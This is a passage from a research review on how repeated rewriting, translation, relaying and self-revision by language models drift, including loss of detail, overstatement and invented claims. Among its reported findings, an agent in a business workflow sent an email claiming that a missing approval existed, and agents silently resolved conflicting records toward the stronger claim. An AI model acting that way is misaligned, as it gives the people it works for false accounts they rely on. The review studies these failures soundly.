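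Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to use such chains to measure GPT-4's prior expectations. In one test, they gave the model a man's age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each and treated the final answers as the model's prior, assuming that its answers approximate Bayesian inference.

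In another test, GPT-4 was given the results of ten coin flips and predicted how many heads there would be in 100 more. A program drew the next ten flips from that prediction. Most chains ended near all heads or all tails. If these endpoints reflected GPT-4's prior, that prior would favor coins that almost always land on the same side.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model with no such belief could produce the same result. Suppose the model repeats the proportion it sees. After three heads in ten flips, it predicts 30 heads in 100. The program's next ten flips will vary by chance, and so will the prediction based on them. Sooner or later a set of flips contains no heads or no tails, and the chain can never leave that state. A chain that starts with three heads has a 30 per cent chance of ending at all heads, so the starting point affects where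 the chain ends. Cui and Yu call the apparent belief a "false prior".

They test for this problem by starting the chain from different values. GPT-4o-mini's coin results depended on the starting value, much as the calculation predicts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's centred on half heads from every start. GPT-4o always ended near all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting no heads. On lifespans, all six models converged to similar answers from different starts. The same model can therefore fit the theory on one task but not on another, at least among these 2024 models.

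Rewriting differs from both tests because a model can copy its input exactly. The instruction also matters, because a model told to make a text more persuasive will draw on what persuasive texts are like, which may differ from what it would consider probable if asked. A pipeline that combines several models has no single prior, and a critic that rejects some changes adds selection.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses selection in a related process, in which simple text generators learn from a collection that contains their own output. Without selection, rare words disappear by chance. If a word makes up a share p of the text and the next batch has M words, the chance that the batch lacks it is (1 − p)^M. A word that occurs once in 10,000 words therefore has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a batch of 10,000 words. Publication rules can preserve complex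 structure if they reward quality or correctness, but not if they merely reflect what is already common.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) also treats retraining on a model's own output as iterated learning, with the model's biases in place of the prior. The convergence proofs do not apply directly to revision loops, because retraining changes the model while a revision loop changes only the text. The same biases can still influence the text in every round.

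### Attractors and cycles

An attractor is a version, or a group of versions, toward which a process moves from many starting points. In one of Bartlett's drawing chains, an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl turned into a cat, a more familiar shape. An attractor can be a fixed point or a pair of versions that alternate forever. If a chain has several groups of versions that it can enter but not leave, the starting text influences which group it ends up in.

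Whether a revision loop repeats itself depends partly on how the model chooses its words. With greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely next word or word fragment. The same input then gives the same output, apart from small technical variations, so a loop that returns to an earlier version will repeat the same cycle indefinitely. With sampling, the model picks randomly among the likely options, so it can leave the cycle.

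Geng and colleagues tested both methods on the first sentences of book chapters, film scripts and news articles. Under greedy decoding, most chains quickly reached a fixed point or a short cycle. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", a small Qwen model alternated between "begin" and "start". A small Llama model changed the sentence to "The story commences with a prologue", then alternated between that and "The narrative begins with a prologue". The original sentence does not mention a story or narrative. The addition may well be right, but both sentences in the cycle contain it, so the chain never removes it.

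With sampling, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences per chain in 50 rounds, depending on the type of text, and 104 to 163 in 500 rounds. Between rounds 451 and 500, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the chains still produced at least one new sentence. Geng and colleagues found that the chains often returned to a small core of sentences but had not settled into a stable mix. Alternating between instructions or models produced more variety, though some sentences still recurred.

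The number of different versions across many runs can rise or fall. It rises when the runs start from the same sentence and the model samples different rewrites, and it falls when they start from different sentences that the model rewrites into the same stock phrase. Geng and colleagues also prove that a round of rewriting can never increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the distributions of possible versions of two starting texts. Variety in wording can therefore grow while the text becomes less informative about its origin. The chain is only sure to converge to a single stable mix of versions if it has just one group of versions it cannot leave and is not locked into a regular cycle, and rewriting by a language model guarantees neither condition.

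These counts treat any reworded sentence as new, so they do not show whether the claims changed. A loop can produce hundreds of paraphrases of one accurate claim, or repeat an invented one word for word. The same distinction between wording and claims applies to measurements of convergence in abstracts that models repeatedly polish and of attractors in relays between models.

### A simple balance of claims

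A small calculation can show how unsupported claims build up. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. U is the number of unsupported claims after t rounds, and S is the number of supported ones:

U(t+1) = (1 − r) × U(t) + a

S(t+1) = (1 − d) × S(t)

Each round removes a share *r* of the existing unsupported claims, adds a number *a* of new ones, and loses a share *d* of the supported claims. Suppose a text starts with 20 supported claims and no unsupported ones, with *a* = 1 and *d* = 0.05. The first round then removes one supported claim and adds one unsupported claim. A single distortion could cause both changes by turning a supported claim into an unsupported one.

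| Corrections and additions | Unsupported claims after 10 rounds | Supported claims after 10 rounds | Unsupported share | Long-run number of unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections (r = 0), one addition per round | 10 | 12 | 46% | Grows without limit |
| Weak correction (r = 0.1), one addition per round | 6.5 | 12 | 35% | 10 |
| Strong correction (r = 0.8), one addition per round | 1.25 | 12 | 9% | 1.25 |
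| No corrections (r = 0), additions halve each round | 2 | 12 | 14% | 2 |

If each round adds *a* unsupported claims and removes a fraction *r* of those already present, their number levels off at *a* ÷ *r*. With weak correction, the number rises slowly toward 10, while with strong correction it comes close to its limit within three rounds. At the limit, each round still adds as many unsupported claims as it removes, so the count could stay steady while the set of claims changes with every version.

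If each round adds half as many unsupported claims as the one before, the loop adds 1, then ½, then ¼ of a claim on average, and the total approaches 2. This could happen if a model fills the obvious gaps early and then finds little else to add. The total levels off even though nothing has corrected the text.

With strong correction, the share of unsupported claims grows from 9 per cent after ten rounds to about 45 per cent after fifty, because the loop keeps losing supported claims. If the losses also halve each round, the text in the last row of the table settles at about 18 supported and 2 unsupported claims. After that the text hardly changes, so a rule that stops the loop when edits become small would leave a tenth of the claims unsupported.

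Real loops will not have constant rates. A new instruction can restart the additions, and a critic may catch obvious inventions more easily than plausible ones. The calculation also treats claims as independent, although one invented claim may lead to others.

Zeng tested whether an error would survive further rounds. In relays run by a small model, he replaced the name of a person responsible for a task with another plausible name after the third round. The wrong name remained three rounds later in 83 to 100 per cent of the chains, depending on the message format. Nothing else in the message indicated the right name.

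## Experiments that pass a text from model to model

Researchers began putting language models into Bartlett's chains in 2023. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that models, like people, favour some kinds of content when they pass on a story. The models favoured negative information over positive, as well as material about threats, social life and biology, and details that fitted gender stereotypes.

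The instruction matters as well. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran relays of 50 rounds with six models of the time, starting from 20 texts written by people. Some chains had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, some had to take inspiration from it for a new text, and some had to continue it. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the end of a chain from its start:

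value after 50 rounds = I + s × value at the start

If the slope s is 0, all chains end at the same value, and if it is close to 1, most of the difference between the starting texts survives. The line also gives the attractor's position, I ÷ (1 − s), where I is the intercept, and its strength, 1 − s. In a hypothetical example for length, if I is 800 characters and s is 0.2, a text of 2,000 characters would end at 1,200 and one of 500 at 900, both moving toward an attractor at 1,000.

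Looser instructions produced stronger attractors. Continuing a text produced the strongest and rephrasing the weakest, and a further experiment that varied only the freedom in the instruction showed the same pattern. Toxicity soon fell to almost nothing. GPT-3.5 shortened the texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. Results after one round were often a poor predictor of results after fifty. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one round but much more toxic after nine.

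Measuring these properties doesn't show whether the claims in a text have changed. For example, a rewritten accident report can keep its length, tone and reading level but describe the culprit as the victim.

### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed and colleagues checked the claims in their translation relays. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to translate 450 short passages from books, film scripts and 2024 news articles. Each passage went from English into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the English versions against the original with the FActScore method, which does not penalise omissions. A falling score means that a growing share of the text is unsupported by the original, whether through distortion or fabrication.

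The score fell in all six languages, most slowly through French, German and Dutch and fastest through Thai. Depending on the model and the type of text, the relays lost accuracy 2.5 to 5.5 times as fast through Thai as through French. Vietnamese and Chinese were mostly in between. Mistral did worse than Llama in every case. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on less text in some of these languages.

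The intermediate versions of the lorry story show how a small error can grow into an invention. After two rounds the story was still nearly right. By the tenth, the lorry had become a bus that received a fine. By the fiftieth, the bus received compensation instead, because a rock had struck it, and there had been an explosion on the road that has no counterpart in the original. English uses "receive" for both fines and compensation, which may be how the vehicle at fault became the victim.

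Translating through several languages harmed accuracy far more than translating through French alone, but accuracy fell no faster than when Mistral translated through Thai alone. In one experiment each round went through French and Thai, and in another it also went through Chinese and German, with the models chosen at random for each step. After ten rounds the original supported only 5 to 8 per cent of the facts in the text, and after a hundred about 4 per cent. Mixing models was not always harmful. When Llama and Mistral both translated through Thai in the same chain, the result was worse than Llama's alone but better than Mistral's.

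Translation is an unusual task for a revision loop, so the researchers also had the models rephrase 30 news articles in English and told them to keep the full meaning. Accuracy fell steadily here too and had not clearly levelled off by the hundredth round.

Two changes slowed the damage. The first was a lower temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next word. With the temperature close to zero, Llama's French relays lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stopped getting worse, as expected of a model that nearly always makes the same choice. At a temperature of 1, they kept getting worse. One article reported that UEFA, the governing body of European football, had fined the English and Irish associations after people booed the national anthems before a match. With the temperature close to zero, the article still reported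 this after a hundred rounds. At 0.75, it said that the anthems had been judged offensive. At 1, it mentioned only penalties for unspecified "incidents". This is vague but not wrong, so a higher temperature doesn't make every text less accurate.

The second change was a stricter prompt. The simplest prompt was just a request for a translation. The standard one added an instruction to preserve all the meaning, and the strictest also included a ban on adding, omitting or modifying any detail. Stricter prompts preserved more facts. But the lorry driver disappeared under the standard prompt, so telling a weak model to preserve all the meaning does not guarantee that it will.

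It is hard to say how much of this carries over to current systems. The largest model in these relays had nine billion parameters, and the strong model in Zeng's relays of work briefs kept almost every fact for six rounds. But six rounds is far fewer than a hundred, and Zeng's briefs stayed in one language.

### Passing on the important parts

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a more capable model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and gave it a different task. In each prompt, they told the model that the text came from an AI agent and asked it to share the important parts with the next model. They repeated each 100-round chain 100 times.

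Ghafouri and Ferrara's main source was an invented 195-word news report about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. It includes a council vote, survey percentages, several dates, two quotations and an opponent's warning that the budget is likely to rise. They listed 26 such details and looked for each one in every version.

On average, 8.8 of the 26 items were left at the end. Most of the others disappeared in the first 20 rounds, by which time the text had shrunk to about 50 words. It lost little after that. The name of the city survived in every chain and the name of the council in half of them. The dates survived in 35 per cent of cases and the result of the vote in 30 per cent. At least half of the quotations and percentages were gone within three rounds, and at least half of the hedges after one.

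As a last step, the researchers asked the model to rewrite the text for a human reader, and the number of details stayed almost the same. The model could not have identified the missing details from the version it was given.

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that these relays delete information without replacing it. They infer this from the falling word count and from an embedding similarity of 0.78 between the last versions and the original. They did not count new claims, and a similarity score cannot rule out a few inventions. The conclusion is still plausible, because a 50-word text that carries nine of the original details has little room for anything else.

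It is hard to tell how much of the loss came from repetition, because the library experiment, unlike the study of medical abstracts by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, has no direct summaries of the same length for comparison. Some loss is expected when asking for the important parts of a report, and a single 50-word summary would also have dropped most of the 26 details.

A missing hedge leads to overstatement only if the claim it qualified is still in the text. A later version that says the library budget will rise has made the opponent's warning stronger, while one that leaves out both the opponent and the warning has only lost information. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that claims were often strengthened in this way, but their list treats a hedge and its claim as separate details, so the survival rates can't show how often it happened.

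They tested the effect on certainty more directly with ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, which had the same content but wording that ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 rounds they all scored near 4.4, with only 0.6 points between the highest and the lowest. The four most cautious texts had become more assertive by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the five boldest had become less assertive by 1.3 to 2.6 points.

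A relay can therefore overstate a tentative claim and understate a firm one. Strengthening a claim is an error if the original caution reflected weak evidence, while toning one down happens to improve it if the original confidence was unsupported. The model had no evidence about sweeteners in either case, and the final level of confidence seems to have come from its usual way of writing.

Other texts in the same study gained material as well as losing it. One source described three views on how organisations should handle personal data and said that each involved trade-offs. By the last round, fewer than one of the three views, on average, was still recognisable by its keywords, and only 59 per cent of the texts still mentioned the trade-offs. The models added numbered lists and talk of frameworks and pillars, none of which were in the source. A list is not an invented fact, but someone who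 reads that an issue "has three pillars" may well take this for an established way of dividing it up, when the source said only that people disagree.

The model's omissions also followed a pattern. When a text contained four arguments about a housing plan or a controversial campus speaker, the model kept 25 per cent of the key ideas in the two strong arguments and 14 per cent of those in the two weak ones. Most of this gap disappeared when each argument was passed along on its own. Arguments for and against were preserved about equally well. The weak arguments apparently lost more because the model had to choose what to keep, so a relay can change the balance of a debate even if it invents nothing.

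### How readers judge the result

Ghafouri and Ferrara also showed original and relayed texts to about 200 online participants for each type of material. Those who read the original library report answered 81 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 42 per cent for those who read the relayed version. Only 1 per cent of the second group could identify the councilman who had voted against the renovation plan, and 2 per cent knew how many jobs it would create. The second group rated their text as less informative but supported the renovation about as much as the first group did.

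Readers rated the relayed versions of the sweetener texts as more credible than the originals. On a seven-point scale, the cautious text went from 3.8 to 4.4 and the boastful one from 3.4 to 4.3. Readers also found the relayed versions' level of confidence more appropriate. No one had checked a claim or added a study that could justify the higher ratings.

The effect did not extend to the relayed text about the campus speaker, which seemed much less fair to both sides than the original (rated 4.5 compared with 6.5), or to relayed personal posts, which seemed less genuine. Readers could notice the loss of balance and feeling, at least when they compared what they read with what they expect of such texts, but a moderate tone in a scientific claim did not alert them to any loss.

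### Adding detail to a claim

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured additions, which the library experiment did not measure. They started with single claims from FEVER, a collection that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia, choosing ones that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each claim passed through five agents. Every agent received only the previous agent's text and had to write a concise verified summary for the next one, although it had no means of verifying the text.

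The models were small, with four to eight billion parameters. In one set of pipelines, the same model did all five steps, and the researchers averaged the results across the five models they tested. In another set, five different models took turns in a fixed order.

After each agent's turn, an automatic test measured the share of statements that neither the original claim nor any available evidence supported. For example, if the original claim is that a film came out in 2002 and an agent writes that it came out in 2002 and won three awards, one of the two statements is unsupported and the share is 0.5. The table also gives results for pipelines that passed along provenance with the text, meaning a record of where the claim came from and what supports it.

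| After agent | One model throughout | Five models in turn | One model, with provenance | Five models, with provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.060 (Qwen) | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.258 | 0.071 (Gemma) | 0.019 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.285 | 0.148 (Llama) | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.301 | 0.466 (Mistral) | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.311 | 0.590 (Granite) | 0.021 | 0.029 |

With one model and no provenance, two-thirds of the final share was present after the first agent. The later agents added 0.051, 0.027, 0.016 and 0.010. If the increases kept shrinking at this rate, the share would level off at about a third. This looks like a loop in which the model soon adds little more and nothing corrects the text, although five steps are too few to be sure.

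The mixed pipeline looks far worse, but its figures are weak evidence about mixing models in general. Mistral's step accounts for 60 per cent of the total increase, and because Mistral always came fourth, the cause could be the model, its position or the text it received. The order also explains the low starting value, because Qwen went first. At the first step all the models worked on the same claims, and Qwen's share was 0.060 while the average for all five was 0.207, so the other four averaged about 0.24. If one of them had gone first, the pipeline would probably have started much higher and risen less.

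Cao and Dou also tested whether each output entailed the original claim and whether the claim entailed the output. After five steps, 63 per cent of the outputs in the one-model pipelines still meant the same as the original, 15 per cent kept the claim but added to it, and 11 per cent contradicted it. In the mixed pipeline, the figures were 31, 29 and 21 per cent. A contradiction is not necessarily an error, because nobody had established that the original claims were true, and a model may be using information from its training to correct a false one. The automatic test would probably also count a remark such as "no source confirms this" as an unsupported addition. Some of the measured increase in additions and contradictions may therefore be caution or correction rather than invention.

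The provenance record contained the claim, whether anything supported it, its source, the evidence and the earlier steps, and each agent had to return the same fields. With this record, the unsupported share stayed near 0.02 in the one-model pipelines and below 0.03 in the mixed one, and about 96 per cent or more of the outputs kept the original meaning.

That is a very large improvement for a change that gives the models no new evidence about the claim. It is unclear which part of the record produced it, because the researchers did not test the parts separately. The models may simply have copied the claim because the form had a separate field for it. They did not always copy the record correctly, and Mistral got all of it right only 65 per cent of the time. Since the original claims had no support, a perfect result means that the fifth agent passes on the same unsupported claim as the first,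 but the reader can now see its status.

### Overstatement in business pipelines

Retelling experiments usually give every participant the same task, whereas each step in a business process tends to have its own. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a short pipeline that turns a technical report into an advertisement. A model in the role of an engineer reads the report and explains it. A second model, the advertising designer, sees only the explanation and drafts the copy. A third, the product manager, sees only the draft and polishes it. The prompts included no instruction to stay close to the report.

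The researchers ran the pipeline three times on each of five product reports and found 61 places where the resulting advertisements departed from the reports, about four per advertisement. They classed 32 as omissions, 24 as exaggerations, 3 as misrepresentations and 2 as fabrications. GPT-5 scored the overall drift on a scale from 1 to 10, and the product averages ranged from 5.7 to 7.3. A score of 4 to 6 means the advertisement leaves out important restrictions, and 7 to 8 means it contains severe inaccuracies.

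Only 3 per cent of the departures were outright inventions, while 39 per cent were overstatements. The true share of overstatement may be higher, because leaving out a restriction can strengthen a claim. For example, the scoring guide describes an advertisement that calls a product "beach-ready" although it is waterproof only in swimming pools. The guide classes this as an omitted restriction, but the advertisement also overstates where the product can be used.

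A single model given the full report might also have exaggerated, because advertising encourages exaggeration. Huang and colleagues did not run that comparison, so their result shows what such a pipeline produces but not how much the handovers contribute to the exaggeration.

A bias toward the stronger claim also appears where nobody has asked for sales copy. *EAIR* (2026) covers teams of agents that handle business workflows. In 50 cases, an agent had to merge a customer record and a deal summary that disagreed. The agent used the more committal version in 41 cases and the less committal one in 9, and it never pointed out the conflict. In one run, an agent noticed that an approval was missing and later sent an email that claimed it existed. Anyone who read only the email would have found the false claim but not how it arose.

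A rule for merging the records reduced drift. Without it, the agents sent 21 messages in 30 runs, and nine contained drift. With it, they again sent 21, but only five did. Removing the time pressure also reduced the number with drift from nine to five, but mainly because the agents sent fewer messages, 13 in all.

### When later models can correct earlier ones

In all the relays so far, each model sees only the latest version. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied chains in which each model sees the original prompt and all the earlier answers. They ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. They scored hallucination from 0 to 1 by combining a comparison against reference facts with the verdict of a judge model.

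In the three-model chains, the hallucination score improved from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. But accuracy, which the researchers measured as agreement with the reference facts, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The hallucination score can improve while accuracy falls because a model can lower the score by saying less. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one answer to the next, they found that the next model had corrected 35 per cent of them, weakened 19 per cent and deleted 11 per cent. Another 4 per cent were right before the revision and then became unsupported or distorted, or were removed unnecessarily. Errors that grew worse made up 7 per cent.

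The order of the models also complicates this result. In the main runs, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 equals the average of all the first answers, and the average for Llama 3 70B equals that of all the third answers, so GPT-5.3 must always have gone first and Llama last. The improvement could simply mean that Llama makes fewer unsupported claims.

A further experiment with six different model orders helps separate the two explanations. GPT-5.3's hallucination score was 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, clearly better than its 0.42 when it went first, so seeing the earlier answers seems to have helped. Its accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions. Chains that ended with Llama had the lowest hallucination scores and the lowest accuracy, so the small loss of accuracy in the main runs may be due more to Llama than to revision.

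None of the chains received new evidence. When the researchers instead gave a single model relevant documents to read, it had a higher hallucination score (0.352) than the three-model chains, but the best accuracy of all the methods they compared (0.815).

### The balance of loss, overstatement and invention

The way the experiments measured change partly explains the apparent contrast between translation, where models invent things, and summarising, where they forget them. Mohamed and colleagues checked the statements in each new version and so could not detect omissions, while Ghafouri and Ferrara's search for details of the original could not reveal additions. Other experiments recorded both. After five steps in Cao and Dou's one-model pipelines, 15 per cent of the outputs had added to the claim, 4 per cent kept only part of it and 7 per cent had lost it. In the advertising pipeline, omissions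 were the largest group of departures. Omissions and exaggerations together made up 92 per cent of the total, but that count is based on just fifteen advertisements.

Comparisons within a single study are better evidence, and they show that the instruction has a large effect. In one of the clearest examples, Ghafouri and Ferrara used social media posts in which the writer announces a new job with joy, hope, anger, anxiety or disgust. After 100 rounds in which the model was asked to share the important parts, 96 per cent of the anxious posts were still mainly anxious. When the researchers then asked it once to share the text with a human reader, only 27 per cent remained anxious and 55 per cent became hopeful. The model added hope that the writer had not expressed, although the prompt asked only for a version for people to read.

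The instructions also affect what a model can do when a text is unclear or thin. A model that only has to pass on the important parts can drop whatever it does not understand. A model that translates has to render every sentence, so a small model that has misread a Thai phrase will write down its misreading. A verified summary of a bare claim requires material that the text cannot provide, as does persuasive copy about an ordinary product. Passing on the important parts should therefore tend to cause loss, translation distortion, and the last two tasks overstatement and fabrication.

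The experiments fit this pattern, but they differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The translation and FEVER relays used small models, while the library relay used a stronger one, and the sources ranged from one sentence to 200 words. A proper test would send the same source through the same model under each of these instructions and count both what is lost and what is added.

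## Experiments in which a model revises its own draft

Rereading a draft can improve it without new evidence, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who has filled in a sudoku can spot a repeated number without learning anything new about the puzzle. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its own answer without help from people, other models, tools or further documents. They have mostly tested it on questions with known answers, where errors are easy to count.

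### Early gains and the first doubts

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested a loop of drafting, criticism and rewriting on seven tasks, for up to four rounds. The loop did especially well on tasks judged by human or GPT-4 preference. When GPT-4 wrote conversational replies, judges preferred the refined reply to the first in 74.6 per cent of cases. In school mathematics, the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. The criticism step often missed errors. When ChatGPT reviewed its own solutions, its feedback on 94 per cent of them was that everything looked good.

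People may prefer a reply that is no better supported. In one of the developers' examples, a user mentions an interest in table tennis and the model first replies that it is a great way to socialise. The critique is that this gives no information about the sport, so the model adds that it requires quick reflexes and good hand-eye coordination, which is true and common knowledge. The same critique of a reply about an obscure local club would push the model toward making something up.

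Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested revision on questions with one right answer. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in its context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
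| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies had reported gains on the same kinds of test, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. A loop that stops as soon as the answer is right can never change a right answer to a wrong one. With this method, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. The questions were multiple-choice, so learning that an answer was wrong also eliminated one option.

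Huang and colleagues attributed one of Self-Refine's gains to its feedback prompt, which explained the task's requirements better than the first prompt did. The task was to write a text that included a long list of given words. When they ran the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered it to 75.1. They also argued that a method that uses several answers should be compared with a vote among the same number of independent answers. On school mathematics, a vote among nine answers got 88.2 per cent right, while a debate between copies of the model that also used nine answers got 83.0.

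### What newer models gain

Newer models can correct themselves on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the clearest gains on satisfiability problems, in which a model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. One revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent and Mistral Large's from 34.6 to 65.0 per cent. It changed at most 2.1 per cent of any model's answers from right to wrong.

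The gains were much smaller on expert-level multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6 per cent of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3 per cent from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. In the word-association game Codenames, where a clue is rarely simply right or wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell.

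*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses material closer to ordinary writing. Its 1,000 problems include essay questions and law exams as well as mathematics, and each has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements. Over five turns without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and ended at 31.3 per cent, while GPT-5 reached 29.1 per cent. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 after each turn which requirements it had missed, it reached 98.4 per cent. Such feedback nearly gives the model the marking scheme, so this result mostly shows that models can follow specific instructions. A checklist of required points also would not detect most invented additions.

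Wan and colleagues found that restating the problem before trying again can work better than criticising the answer. One round of Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 84.7 to 52.0 per cent. When the model instead restated the puzzle's rules and constraints in general terms before trying again, it scored 85.7 per cent.

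A second attempt gives a model more time to work, whether or not it sees its first answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of seeing the first answer from the effect of trying again. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, gave a second answer with their first in view and, in a separate condition, without it. The researchers repeated this ten times. When the models had to match a mathematical answer to the reasoning behind it, seeing the first answer made no significant difference for four models and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly worse. When they rated film reviews from 1 to 10, it made all five significantly less accurate. On questions about the order of events, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 53.0 to 54.8 per cent. The paper's text reports no significant gains, but its statistics include this one.

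Paid online workers improved on all three tasks under the same instructions. Those instructions may have made the models' revisions worse, however, because the model had to say whether it agreed with a first answer presented as another annotator's. A neutral prompt for the film ratings limited changes to cases where the model found a specific error. The models then revised far less often, and revision still did some harm, but less.

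Tao and colleagues also let GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revise up to five times on the mathematical task. Almost all of any change in accuracy came from the first revision. In a test of newer models, one revision lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 0.4 points and GPT-5.2's by 1.1 points. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that accuracy was mostly flat after the first step. The meaning of open-ended answers kept drifting in later rounds, which a flat accuracy curve would not show.

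Tao and colleagues conclude from these results that a model cannot become more certain of the right answer by looking at its own draft unless it receives outside information. This is too strong as a general rule. The formula in a satisfiability problem determines which answers are right, so the prompt already contains all the information needed, and a second pass lets the model use it better. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with fresh attempts, so some of their gains may come from the extra work alone. The conclusion does hold for a fact that is missing from both the prompt and the model's training.

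### Errors that lead to further errors

An early error can also cause new ones. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards. When the first word was wrong, the explanation had to be wrong too. GPT-4 claimed that 9677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. It correctly answered no when asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677.

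Across three types of question, ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its own false explanations when shown them in a new session, and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent, so most of these claims did not come from a lack of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models made the claims because they fit what the models had already written, an effect the paper calls snowballing. The team chose questions that are very hard to answer without working them out first, and the error rate fell sharply when the models reasoned before answering.

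Snowballing in this experiment happened within a single answer. A revision loop creates a similar situation when the model has to back up a claim introduced in an earlier round, as in the last round of the library example. The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to ask about a claim without including the text that depends on it.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how a wrong draft affects the next attempt. They gave models difficult problems with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt, and told them to check those solutions before solving the problem. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft reduced the accuracy of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9 to 17.5 per cent. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 88.8 to 88.1 per cent, although it fell from 91.1 to 84.8 per cent on problems from another competition. Gemini 3 Pro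 was similarly robust.

In an arithmetic game, when models revised a wrong draft, their new solutions were closer to its structure than solutions written without it. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove this effect. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, both right and wrong, its accuracy gradually declined, whereas a vote among its independent answers became more accurate as the number of answers grew.

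Invented material can also persist. In the multi-turn conversations of *HalluHard* (2026), 3 to 20 per cent of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. Those later turns had their own questions, so a loop that rewrites the whole text each time could well preserve more incorrect references.

### When the writer is also the judge

Many loops ask a model to score its own drafts and keep the best one. Self-bias is the average amount by which the model overrates its own text:

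self-bias = average of (model's score for its own text − true score)

In practice, the true score usually comes from human raters. Suppose the model writes a draft containing a kind of error it can't detect, then scores the draft and rewrites it. If the rewrite makes the error less visible, or just sounds better, the model's own score rises and the loop keeps the new version. The next round starts from that version, and the model's critique is even less likely to find fault with it.

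The gap between a model's score and a draft's actual quality can grow even if the model has no preference for its own writing. Suppose every draft deserves 10 points, and the model's score is equally likely to be 8 or 12. A single draft scores 10 on average. If the loop keeps the better-scoring of two drafts, the kept draft scores 11 on average, and with ten drafts the average is almost 12. The scores rise because the loop selects drafts the model has overrated, even though the text is no better.

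In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English and refine the translations for ten rounds. A translation lost one point for a minor error and five for a major one, down to a minimum of −25. The loop accepted a rewrite only if the model gave it a better score. A graduate student then scored samples of the Yoruba translations by the same rules. GPT-4 overrated its first translations by an average of 8.1 points and its translations after ten rounds by 14.6. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in quality, although the English became more fluent according to an automatic measure.

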